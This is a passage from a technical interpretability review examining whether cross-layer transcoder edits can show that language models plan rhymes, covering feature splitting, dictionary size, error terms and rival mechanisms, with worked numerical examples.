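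This also makes the experiment a poor test of transfer. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it would contain neither the suppressed nor the injected features at that position, leaving no prediction about them to test in the original model. The experiment shows that the decoder directions can steer the model, but it doesn't show that the model was using them.

Because of a programming error, Jacopin had earlier believed that some of these features were active. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream just before a layer's MLP. The earlier code read it just after the MLP had added its output, so it gave the encoder a kind of input it was not trained on. As a result, three rhyme features on Gemma appeared to have activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 at the last token. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero.

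Jacopin determined which input was correct by reconstructing the MLP's output from each one. At layer 25, the reconstruction from the stream before the MLP had a cosine of 0.945 with the true output, while the one from the stream after it was worse than predicting zero. The steering experiments hadn't exposed the error because they used only the decoders. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the earlier paper built on this code, also called the last token the "planning site". Its July 2026 revision corrects both points and says that edits at the line break don't affect the rhyme in these models.

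### Why the results differ from Haiku's

Model size is the simplest explanation. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, but Jacopin assumes Haiku is roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the sweep. Larger Qwen-3 models were better at choosing "an", rhyming and adapting short phrases. Small models may also have little to plan, since the base version of Gemma 2 2B rhymed in Jacopin's tests only when the prompt included an example couplet.

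Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) swapped internal states between prompts and found that Gemma-3 27B carried the rhyme at the line break, while Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B did not, so architecture or training must matter as well. Some signs of planning also appear in small models. *What's the plan?* reports successful rhyme steering in models as small as 1B parameters, though this was at whichever position and layer worked best.

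Jacopin's method of finding features could explain why those edits failed at the line break, but it doesn't explain the other studies' results. Hanna and Ameisen traced features from the rhyming word, as Lindsey and colleagues had, and found a circuit that retrieves the rhyme late. Nainani and colleagues also selected features by their effect on the output, and found no early plan for "habit" in Gemma 2 2B. Because they relied on decoder directions, it is still possible that both they and Jacopin missed a plan. But Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break, without using any features, and the rhyme hardly ever changed.

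Transcoder quality matters most when interpreting the weak results. The open cross-layer transcoders have between about 400,000 and 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku's, and the strength of Jacopin's edits varied enormously between transcoders. Where an edit barely worked even at the last token, as on Qwen-3, its failure at the line break is almost no evidence about planning. On Gemma and Llama, the edits were strong enough to control the next word, so weak steering is a less plausible explanation for the weak results. These edits could still have missed a plan if the transcoder lacked features for the planned word.

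## Feature splitting and the choice of transcoder

A transcoder may split its representation of a planned word across several features in a way that makes edits misleading. The features a researcher finds, and the size of the effect from editing them, then depend partly on the transcoder's size and training.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one concept divides into several narrower features. Most research on it concerns sparse autoencoders, but transcoders are trained with a similar sparsity penalty, so they probably split concepts for the same reasons.

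Some splits are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a split that is harder to recognise, in which a two-valued position attribute in GPT-2 Small was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small and seemingly arbitrary set of prompts.

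In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one is active, and the specific feature writes the general concept as well as its own. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with "S" but inactive on "short". On that token, a feature for the word "short" supplied the information about its first letter. The "starts with S" component of its decoder direction was only about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed this component, turning the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

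The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because it represents "short" with one active feature instead of two, with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a type of splitting in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the specific cases".

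Splitting can make an edit incomplete, because the researcher may change only some of the split features. Absorption can make the result misleading. Suppose a transcoder has a feature for rhyming with "grab it", and a "rabbit" feature has absorbed it. When the model plans "rabbit", the rhyme feature is inactive, so it doesn't appear in the attribution graph and multiplying its activation does nothing. Turning off the "rabbit" feature removes both the word and the sound. A researcher might conclude that the model derives the sound from the word, when the transcoder has only combined the two in one feature. Haiku's graph for the carrot couplet did contain separate rhyme features, so absorption was at most partial there.

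### How much of a plan an edit removes

Suppose that five active features carry 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of a planned word's effect on the end of the line, and that a researcher finds the first two. Setting them to zero removes 65% of the effect. Setting them to minus their original value removes 130%, because it takes away their contribution and adds an equal push in the opposite direction. If the edited features carry a share $c$ of the effect and the researcher multiplies their activations by $m$, the edit removes

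$$(1-m)\,c$$

of the original effect. The multiple needed to remove all of it is $m = 1 - 1/c$.

| Features found | Share of the effect | Removed at 0 | Removed at −1 | Multiple that removes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 100% | 200% | 0 |
| The first two | 65% | 65% | 130% | −0.54 |
| The first only | 40% | 40% | 80% | −1.5 |
| One of the smallest | 10% | 10% | 20% | −9 |

If the word changes only once an edit removes more than 80% of the effect, setting the first two features to zero will fail, even though the plan is real and both features are part of it. Setting them to −1 will succeed, despite the researcher having missed 35% of the plan. The strength an edit needs therefore depends partly on how many of the relevant features the researcher has found. For instance, if the edited features carried only a fifth of a concept, cancelling it completely would take a strength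 of −4.

This arithmetic holds only if the effects add up and all five features push in the same direction. If one feature represents rabbits as pets and another rabbits as food, reversing the first pushes the model away from pets but doesn't cancel the second. That push might change the line for reasons unrelated to removing a plan.

The example also assumes that all five features are active at once. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of splitting in which each piece is active on a different set of inputs. In this model, a single feature carries the whole concept on any one prompt, so editing that feature changes the whole concept, but the same edit may do nothing on the next prompt. Real transcoders also contain pieces that are active together. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features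 active on the word "Digital", which respond to the word in different letter cases and contexts.

When a larger dictionary splits a concept into several features that are active together, testing them one at a time understates the concept's importance. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes this argument about features that influence attention: each piece sends the attention head only a scaled-down version of the signal that a single feature would have sent. Each piece could therefore fail a test that the single feature would have passed.

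### The "during" test

Researchers often label a feature "say X" if it makes the model more likely to output the word X. To find out whether such features are as general as their labels suggest, Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A true "say during" feature should be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. The features also seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. They may still be interpretable, for example if each represents a different kind of context that calls for "during".

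The test covers a single word, but if planned words split in the same way, splitting affects both injection and suppression. A "green" feature taken from another poem may be one of many "green" features, and not the one Haiku would use in the new poem. This could be one reason why injected features often need unusually high activations. The "rabbit" features from the carrot couplet could also be inactive in another poem where Haiku is planning to write "rabbit", in which case a search for those features would miss the plan.

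A smaller transcoder might have more general features but would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead kept large transcoders and grouped related features by hand into supernodes.

### Supernodes and the judgement they require

In the five-feature example, a supernode containing all five features would let the researcher remove the whole effect by setting the features to zero.

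A person has to decide which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder directions or by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They therefore group features by the contexts that activate them, the words they promote or their connections, depending on the claim they are making. They generally want features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction.

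Some features only partly fit the label of their group. The group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Including it may be right on a prompt about Jordan, where it carries some of the relevant information. But suppressing the group also suppresses whatever else that feature represents, and readers can't tell this from the label "Michael Jordan".

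Grouping features lets an edit cover more of the concept, but it doesn't show how much of the concept is covered. The attribution graph can provide an estimate, because the edges into a feature add up to its input. If a "rabbit" supernode supplies 65% of the input to a feature for saying "rabbit", setting the supernode to zero should remove about that much of the input in the local replacement model. The remaining 35% may come from other concepts, from "rabbit" features the researcher overlooked, or from error nodes. Reporting the supernode's share alongside the steering strength would help readers judge whether a strong edit was compensating for missing features.

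A group of features is also less convincing if the researcher adds or drops features until the edit works. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the group on some prompts and testing it on others. Feature splitting makes that difficult because different features in the group may be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their manual grouping makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

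### Larger dictionaries reconstruct better but respond worse

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features on their 18-layer model. The larger ones had lower reconstruction error with about the same number of active features. They also matched the original model's next token more often and scored higher on automated tests of interpretability.

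Agreement under perturbation did not improve in the same way. The largest dictionaries predicted the direction of a change slightly less accurately, and its size several layers later much less accurately. The 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are therefore a reason to expect it to describe Haiku's activations in detail, but not to expect it to predict accurately how Haiku responds to edits.

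The two measures can diverge because training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP's values, not its slopes, and a larger dictionary can improve the values while making the slopes worse. Suppose that an MLP's true output is $y = x$ and that $x$ is always 1 or 2 in the training text. A small dictionary might learn $0.9x$, which has errors of 0.1 and 0.2. A larger one might use two features:

$$r(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$$

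This gives exactly 1 and 2 on the training text. Suppose an edit lowers $x$ from 1 to 0.75. The true output falls by 0.25. The small dictionary predicts a fall of 0.225, while the larger one, despite its perfect reconstruction, predicts a fall of 0.5, twice the true change. At $x = 2$, where the larger dictionary's slope is zero, it would predict no effect from a small edit.

Features that were inactive before the edit may add to the problem, because the local replacement model can switch them on in response to a perturbation, and a larger dictionary has more of them. If a perturbation wrongly activated one inactive feature in 100,000, it would activate 3 in the smallest of these transcoders and 100 in the largest. With JumpReLU, each would also start at its threshold value instead of rising gradually from zero. Ameisen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect that frozen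 normalisation denominators distort magnitudes, but that alone doesn't explain why larger dictionaries do worse, because the local replacement model freezes the denominators whatever the transcoder's size.

The effect may also not be due to size alone, because Ameisen and colleagues trained the larger transcoders for more steps.

Larger dictionaries may also represent a concept less reliably when it occurs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected passages that activated a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and measured how often the feature was active on the new text. In autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this rate averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Flaws in the generated text rarely explained the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed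 to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features, which matter most for planned words, since any particular word is rare. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in autoencoders for GPT-2, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features. The number of features allowed to be active also grew, so dictionary size may not be the only cause. Neither study tested transcoders. If the pattern holds for them, a larger transcoder would have features for more planned words, but each feature would be more likely to be missing from the graph of a poem where it belongs.

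### Effects that vary with the transcoder and the feature

Jacopin measured how much the same kind of edit could raise the probability of an injected word with different open cross-layer transcoders. These edits worked at or next to the last token of the prompt, so they test how much a feature can raise a word's probability, not whether the model planned the word. The table gives the injected word's probability, in chances per million, before the edit and at the best position and strength. Sizes are per layer for the Qwen-3 transcoders and totals for the others.

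| Model and transcoder | Rhyme suppressed | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | -out | 0.048 | 482,000 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | -ee | 1.1 | 853,000 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.27 | 9,100 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.029 | 4.5 | 157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.11 | 1.8 | 16.4 |
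| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.27 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.21 | 0.82 | 3.8 |

The ratios range from 3.8 to about 10 million, but they can mislead on their own. The 157-fold increase leaves the word with a probability of less than 1 in 200,000, and the 33,860-fold increase leaves it below 1%.

Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not on the model, but the comparison can't separate the two. One group trained the Gemma and Llama transcoders with ReLU activations, another trained all the Qwen-3 transcoders with JumpReLU, and no model had transcoders from both groups. The model, the training method and the activation function therefore all change together. Width differs only slightly, since the Qwen-3 transcoders also have roughly half a million features in total.

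The number of active features differs far more. At each position, 179 to 390 features were active in the Gemma and Llama transcoders, compared with 8,735 to 55,116 in those for Qwen-3. If a transcoder spreads its output over tens of thousands of features, each feature probably contributes very little. That would help explain why the edits on Qwen-3, which injected only one feature, had such small effects.

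The two transcoders for Qwen3-0.6B provide a better comparison, because the model, the rhyme and the injected word, "myself", are the same. The highest probability was 0.9% with one and about 1.5 in a million with the other, so the model can't be the only thing that matters. Width is also an unlikely explanation, because the two transcoders have similar widths. They do differ in that one was a development version and the other a production version.

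Much of that difference may be due to the choice of one feature. With the development transcoder, Jacopin first injected the top feature for the whole rhyme group, which raised the probability by a factor of only 3.5, to about 1 in a million if the baseline was the same. Injecting the feature whose decoder direction best matched "myself" instead produced the 33,860-fold increase, to 0.9%. But the most specific feature isn't always the best choice. On the poems with the "-teen" rhyme, the broader feature did about three times better than the word-specific one. An experiment that injects one hand-picked feature can therefore fail because of that choice, even if the model and the transcoder are suitable.

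### Two sizes on the same model

The two transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, are the closest thing to a comparison of widths. Both come from the same group and use ReLU.

When Gemma wrote a whole line after an edit at the line break, the injected word nearly always came first with the smaller transcoder, but in only 366 of 720 lines with the larger one. Jacopin injected "around" at strength 25 with the smaller transcoder and "can" at strength 10 with the larger, so the choice of word or the strength might account for the gap, rather than the size of the transcoder.

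Jacopin's reanalysis of earlier sweeps compares the transcoders more fairly because it covers many injected features and uses strength 10 throughout. With the smaller transcoder, injecting a feature raised the word's probability to at least 10% in 9 of 136 pairings of a prompt and a feature (6.6%). With the larger one, it did so in 16 of 264 (6.1%). A sixfold increase in width made little difference to how often the edits worked. However, the injected features differed between the two transcoders, and strength 10 may not be an equally large edit in both, since their decoder directions may differ in length. The comparison also doesn't test whether the larger transcoder better predicts the effects of editing features that the model was using.

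### Do dictionaries find stable units?

Larger or better-trained transcoders might converge on a single correct list of features, if one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction because they added information it lacked. Others mostly duplicated information it already had and improved reconstruction only when they replaced the corresponding features.

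Larger dictionaries combine concepts as well as split them. A small dictionary might describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger one can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

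A large transcoder might likewise have a feature for "rabbit" at the end of a comparison, which would matter for the carrot couplet. Injecting that feature could produce both "like a" and "rabbit". This would look like backward planning, but the feature itself would have supplied some of the words leading up to the rhyme. Testing whether the edit also works with separate features for the word and the comparison would help distinguish this effect from backward planning.

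Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders trained in the same way from different random starting points learn different features. They also show that it isn't obvious what "the same feature" means, since two features can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or always be active together but have unrelated directions. The decoder direction determines what injecting a feature adds, while the activation determines what setting it to zero removes. Two "rabbit" features from different transcoders might therefore have similar effects when injected but not when suppressed.

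Splitting doesn't have to continue forever, though. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the measured number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. So how much a concept splits depends on the penalty as well as the dictionary size.

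Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. That is reasonable when looking for hypotheses, but it gives the researcher another way to select a successful edit after the fact. If a plan appears with only one of five transcoders, the researcher should also report the other four results, because they are part of the evidence.

### Nested dictionaries

Nested dictionaries, often called Matryoshka dictionaries, are an attempt to keep both general and specific concepts. Training requires a small group of features to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger group that includes it, and so on. Features in the smallest group have to be general because the specific ones aren't available to fill gaps.

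*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of the problem that nesting should solve. An ordinary dictionary may have separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that general category. A nested transcoder might have one general "rabbit" feature for the planned word as well as narrower ones for particular contexts, which would reduce the need for supernodes.

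Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of dictionaries. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers could use these to repeat planning experiments on much larger open models than Jacopin used. *Tree SAE* (2026) takes a different approach and learns a hierarchy of features directly.

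Tian and colleagues found that feature sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka autoencoders, so nesting does not solve every problem of scale. None of these studies tests whether edits found with a nested transcoder transfer better to the original model, so the case for using one in planning experiments is still mostly theoretical.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Existing planning studies can't show how width affects transfer. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with the same number of features per layer for every Qwen-3 model they tested. Holding width constant keeps it from confounding their comparison of model sizes, but a transcoder of that width may capture a smaller share of what the 14-billion-parameter model represents than of what the 0.6-billion-parameter model represents.

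A clean test of the effect of width would train several sizes of the same type of transcoder on one model, using the same data, activation function and average number of active features. Each size would need several random starting points, because otherwise a difference caused by the starting point could be mistaken for an effect of width. The amount of training is harder to hold fixed. Equal training may leave the largest transcoders undertrained, while training each one until it stops improving gives the largest more data. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the choice affects the result.

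The edits would also have to be comparable across transcoders. Editing one "rabbit" feature in each would have a weaker effect in the larger transcoders if they split the word across more features. Researchers could use a fixed rule, such as editing the strongest "rabbit" features until they account for 80% of the word's effect in the graph. They would suppress these features by setting them to zero, and inject vectors of equal length into the original model. The poems, target words and patched layers would stay the same.

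A comparison of transcoders should use the gap between the predicted and measured change in the planned word's probability, for both successful and failed edits. A larger transcoder could produce stronger edits and still predict their effects less accurately.

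## How unexplained computation can hide another planning mechanism

Even a carefully chosen transcoder with carefully grouped features leaves part of the original model's computation undescribed. That part may contain the rest of the plan researchers have found, or a different mechanism that normally chooses the rhyme. Edits to the visible features can succeed in either case.

### Controlling a word and choosing it

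Suppose that in the carrot couplet the score for "rabbit" gets 1 unit of support from a visible plan feature and 3 units from the error term. "Habit" has a score of 2 from other sources, and a "green" feature adds 1 unit to "green" for each unit of steering strength. With these invented numbers, the model picks the word with the highest score:

| Edit | "rabbit" | "habit" | "green" | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
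| None | 4 | 2 | 0 | rabbit |
| Plan feature set to 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | rabbit |
| Plan feature set to −2 times its value | 1 | 2 | 0 | habit |
| "Green" feature injected at strength 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | green |
| Error term's support removed | 1 | 2 | 0 | habit |

Removing the plan feature takes away a quarter of the support for "rabbit", so the last word stays the same. Injecting "green" at strength 5 changes the word, but it would have done so whether the plan feature supplied all 4 units of that support or none. The injection shows that the "green" feature can control the last word, but it isn't evidence that features of this kind usually determine it.

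Setting the plan feature to −2 times its value also changes the word, but it removes 3 units when the feature supplied only 1. The researcher's conclusion is still right if the error term contains more of the same plan, but wrong if it contains something else, such as a stored association between "grab it" and "rabbit". The researcher can't find out which it contains by editing the features in this example.

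The attribution graph does provide a warning, because it would show three-quarters of the support for "rabbit" coming from error nodes.

### Why a plan in the error term is hard to trace

A researcher can trace a feature back through the graph to whatever activated it, but can't do this for an error node, because it has no inputs. If an error node at the line break supports "rabbit", the graph can't show whether that support depends on "grab it", on "carrot" or on something else. The graph also has no edges from one error node to another, even though the error at layer 10 may depend on something the transcoder failed to reconstruct at layer 5, so a hidden plan that develops over several layers would look like several unrelated sources.

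The error is still a vector with a known value, and its outgoing edges show which features and words it promotes. A researcher could therefore see that the error at the line break promotes "rabbit", but would not know why.

Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" to describe the computation that their features miss, which they attribute partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept. In one example, Haiku refuses a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling. Features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how Haiku recognised the request. Editing the refusal features might well change the answer, but we still wouldn't know what activated them.

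The transcoder probably does so badly on that prompt because it is unlike most text. A couplet is more ordinary, so the transcoder's errors on it may matter less. But the problem isn't limited to strange prompts. In the replication by several organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important circuits.

The local replacement model holds each error constant, even where an edit would change it in the original model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how this can affect predictions. Li used sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, that keep only the 16 highest-scoring features at each position. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 84% of cases. In the autoencoders Li tested, the features that switched on or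 off typically corresponded to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activations, and a change in the error cancelled the excess.

Li then tried to predict how such edits would affect the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The test put the predicted feature values into the model but kept the error term from before the edit. A method that accounted for the switching predicted the features much more accurately than one that ignored it, but predicted the model's output less accurately because the change in the error term was still missing. Its output predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the method that ignored switching and 0.237 for assuming that the edit had no effect.

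This result depends on features switching abruptly. In a pair of autoencoders with ReLU features, which rise gradually from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change in feature activations. The features in Haiku's transcoder do switch abruptly because they use JumpReLU, but Li did not test JumpReLU or transcoders.

Errors can also contain information that the model uses for its task. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes preliminary tests on Gemma 2 2B with phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the error vectors with those from a phrase that requires the other verb form shifted the model's predictions towards that form.

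Alternatively, an autoencoder may create part of the error itself, and removing errors may do damage only because later layers receive unfamiliar input. This could explain why the model does badly without the errors, but it doesn't easily explain why errors from another phrase make that phrase's verb more likely. However, removing errors in the residual stream did much more damage than removing errors in MLP or attention outputs. Transcoders approximate MLP outputs, so their errors may matter less than these results suggest.

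### A known circuit with a missing step

A transcoder can miss part of a mechanism even when its reconstruction error is zero. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small hand-built network. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each +1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

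$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The values of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ add up to 2 only when both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

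The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both kinds reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features.

The CLT replaced a two-step calculation with a single-step lookup table that used only eight first-layer features. Four of these features each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs of equal inputs and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

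The real network and the CLT respond differently to an edit between the layers. With the inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, the values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Erasing $e$ before the second layer leaves a sum of 1, so the real network's $i$ falls to 0. The CLT's features read the inputs before this edit, so they still write $i = 1$.

Having to match the model at every layer should limit such shortcuts. Olah draws an analogy to two sorting algorithms, which would probably be the same algorithm if they had to agree on the contents of memory after every step. The argument works better for per-layer transcoders, which start each layer from the model's true state. In the toy network, the cross-layer transcoder matched both layers and still skipped the second calculation.

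The sparsity penalty for this shortcut is small because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, their combined length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the amount added by the extra vectors. The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that the single feature would also count as 9. They hadn't trained a CLT this way, and an informal trial on Qwen-3 made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

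A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs, but no transcoder could store every possible text, so CLTs trained on language models may skip fewer steps. The evidence from these models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

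We would expect both patterns if CLTs skip steps, but they could also appear if one concept really does persist through many layers, because a single early feature is then a reasonable way to describe it. In the Gemma comparison, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different research groups, so other differences in training could have contributed.

For example, Gemma has memorised the MIT licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

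The edit worked on the original model, so the CLT was at least missing something that can affect the model's output. This doesn't show that Gemma normally uses the grammatical step for the memorised text. The researchers accept that the CLT might be right about this prompt, and that the per-layer transcoders might have introduced an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use.

A cross-layer transcoder could merge two steps of planning a rhyme, such as choosing a sound and then choosing a word with that sound, into one feature. Editing that feature would change the rhyme in the original model, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect a second step.

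### The case for cross-layer features

Ameisen and colleagues accept the risk of skipped steps because per-layer transcoders have a different problem. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Since normalisation divides by that norm, information shrinks relative to the rest unless the model keeps amplifying it. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the feature for one round of amplification, the researcher can't trace the path further back. A cross-layer feature avoids this by replacing the whole series of amplifications, as in the Copenhagen example.

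That simplification also removed the loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. To see how this could affect an edit, suppose that each layer adds half of Copenhagen's strength to Denmark and half of Denmark's to Copenhagen. A researcher removes 1 unit of Denmark from the residual stream partway through the model. The loss spreads as follows:

| Layers after the edit | Loss of Copenhagen | Loss of Denmark | Loss of Denmark predicted without a loop |
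|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.56 | 1 |

A cross-layer transcoder whose early Copenhagen feature writes fixed amounts to all later layers would predict a loss of 1 throughout. The direction would be right, but after four layers the prediction would underestimate the loss by more than half. Ameisen and colleagues don't establish whether the original model contains the loop, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one. In a poem, the word "rabbit" and its rhyming sound might reinforce each other in the same way.

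In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with equal numbers of parameters. The difference wasn't dramatic, though, and skipped steps can also raise this score. They list it as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

The toy study suggests testing this in a given case by blocking what the earlier layers pass to the later ones. The behaviour should stay mostly intact if several layers each add to the same concept independently, but fail if a later layer needs the earlier result. None of the rhyming experiments described so far includes this test.

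### Circuit tracing on a partly known mechanism

Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a task where researchers already knew part of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it.

The CLT's features were clearly relevant to the task. Several were active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But they divided the work up differently from the neurons:

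- The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would promote 1762 even for a war that began in 1790.
- Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11.
- One feature promoted even years after odd starting years, which is no help in finding a later year.
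- A fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

A general push towards large numbers, combined with features for particular starting years, can produce sensible answers. This combination looks more like a collection of special cases than the comparison the neurons seemed to perform. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to be sparse. Goodfire's method may also have contributed, since it selected the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect on the output in isolation, by adding up its decoder vectors across layers. Using many prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit.

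Goodfire's analysis didn't include edits, so it doesn't test whether they transfer to the original model. But it shows that a CLT can find useful features while giving a misleading impression of how general a mechanism is. If editing the feature for 11 changed the predicted year, the model could be using either a general comparison or a list of special cases. Likewise, the effect of editing "rabbit" in one couplet could come from either a general procedure for finding rhymes or a memorised pair of words.

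### Rival mechanisms for the rhyme

At least three other mechanisms could produce the rhyme in an unedited poem and still allow an injected "green" feature to change the ending. The table gives the expected result of four edits for each mechanism acting alone. "Changes" means the model no longer writes "rabbit".

| What normally leads to "rabbit" | Zero the visible plan features | Swap the errors at the line break | Block attention from the second line to the first line's words | Zero many weak features together |
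|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan in the visible features | Changes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| A plan in the error term | Stays | Changes | Stays | Stays |
| A rhyme fetched late by attention | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Many weak features | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |

To swap the errors, a researcher would take two poems, A and B, with different rhymes. The researcher would run the model on poem A, holding the MLP outputs at the line break, in a range of layers, at one of these mixtures of reconstruction and error:

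$$\text{error swap: } \hat{y}_A + e_B, \qquad \text{feature swap: } \hat{y}_B + e_A$$

If the error swap changes the ending to poem B's rhyme and the feature swap doesn't, the error term contains most of the information about the rhyme. The opposite result would be evidence for a plan in the visible features. Both swaps create states that neither poem would produce, so they could also disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. As a control, the researcher could swap in errors from a third poem with the same planned ending as poem A, which should leave the ending unchanged.

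The rhyming studies discussed so far don't report an error swap. The subject-verb tests on Gemma are the closest precedent for one. Experiments that replace a model's whole internal state at the line break change the features and the error together.

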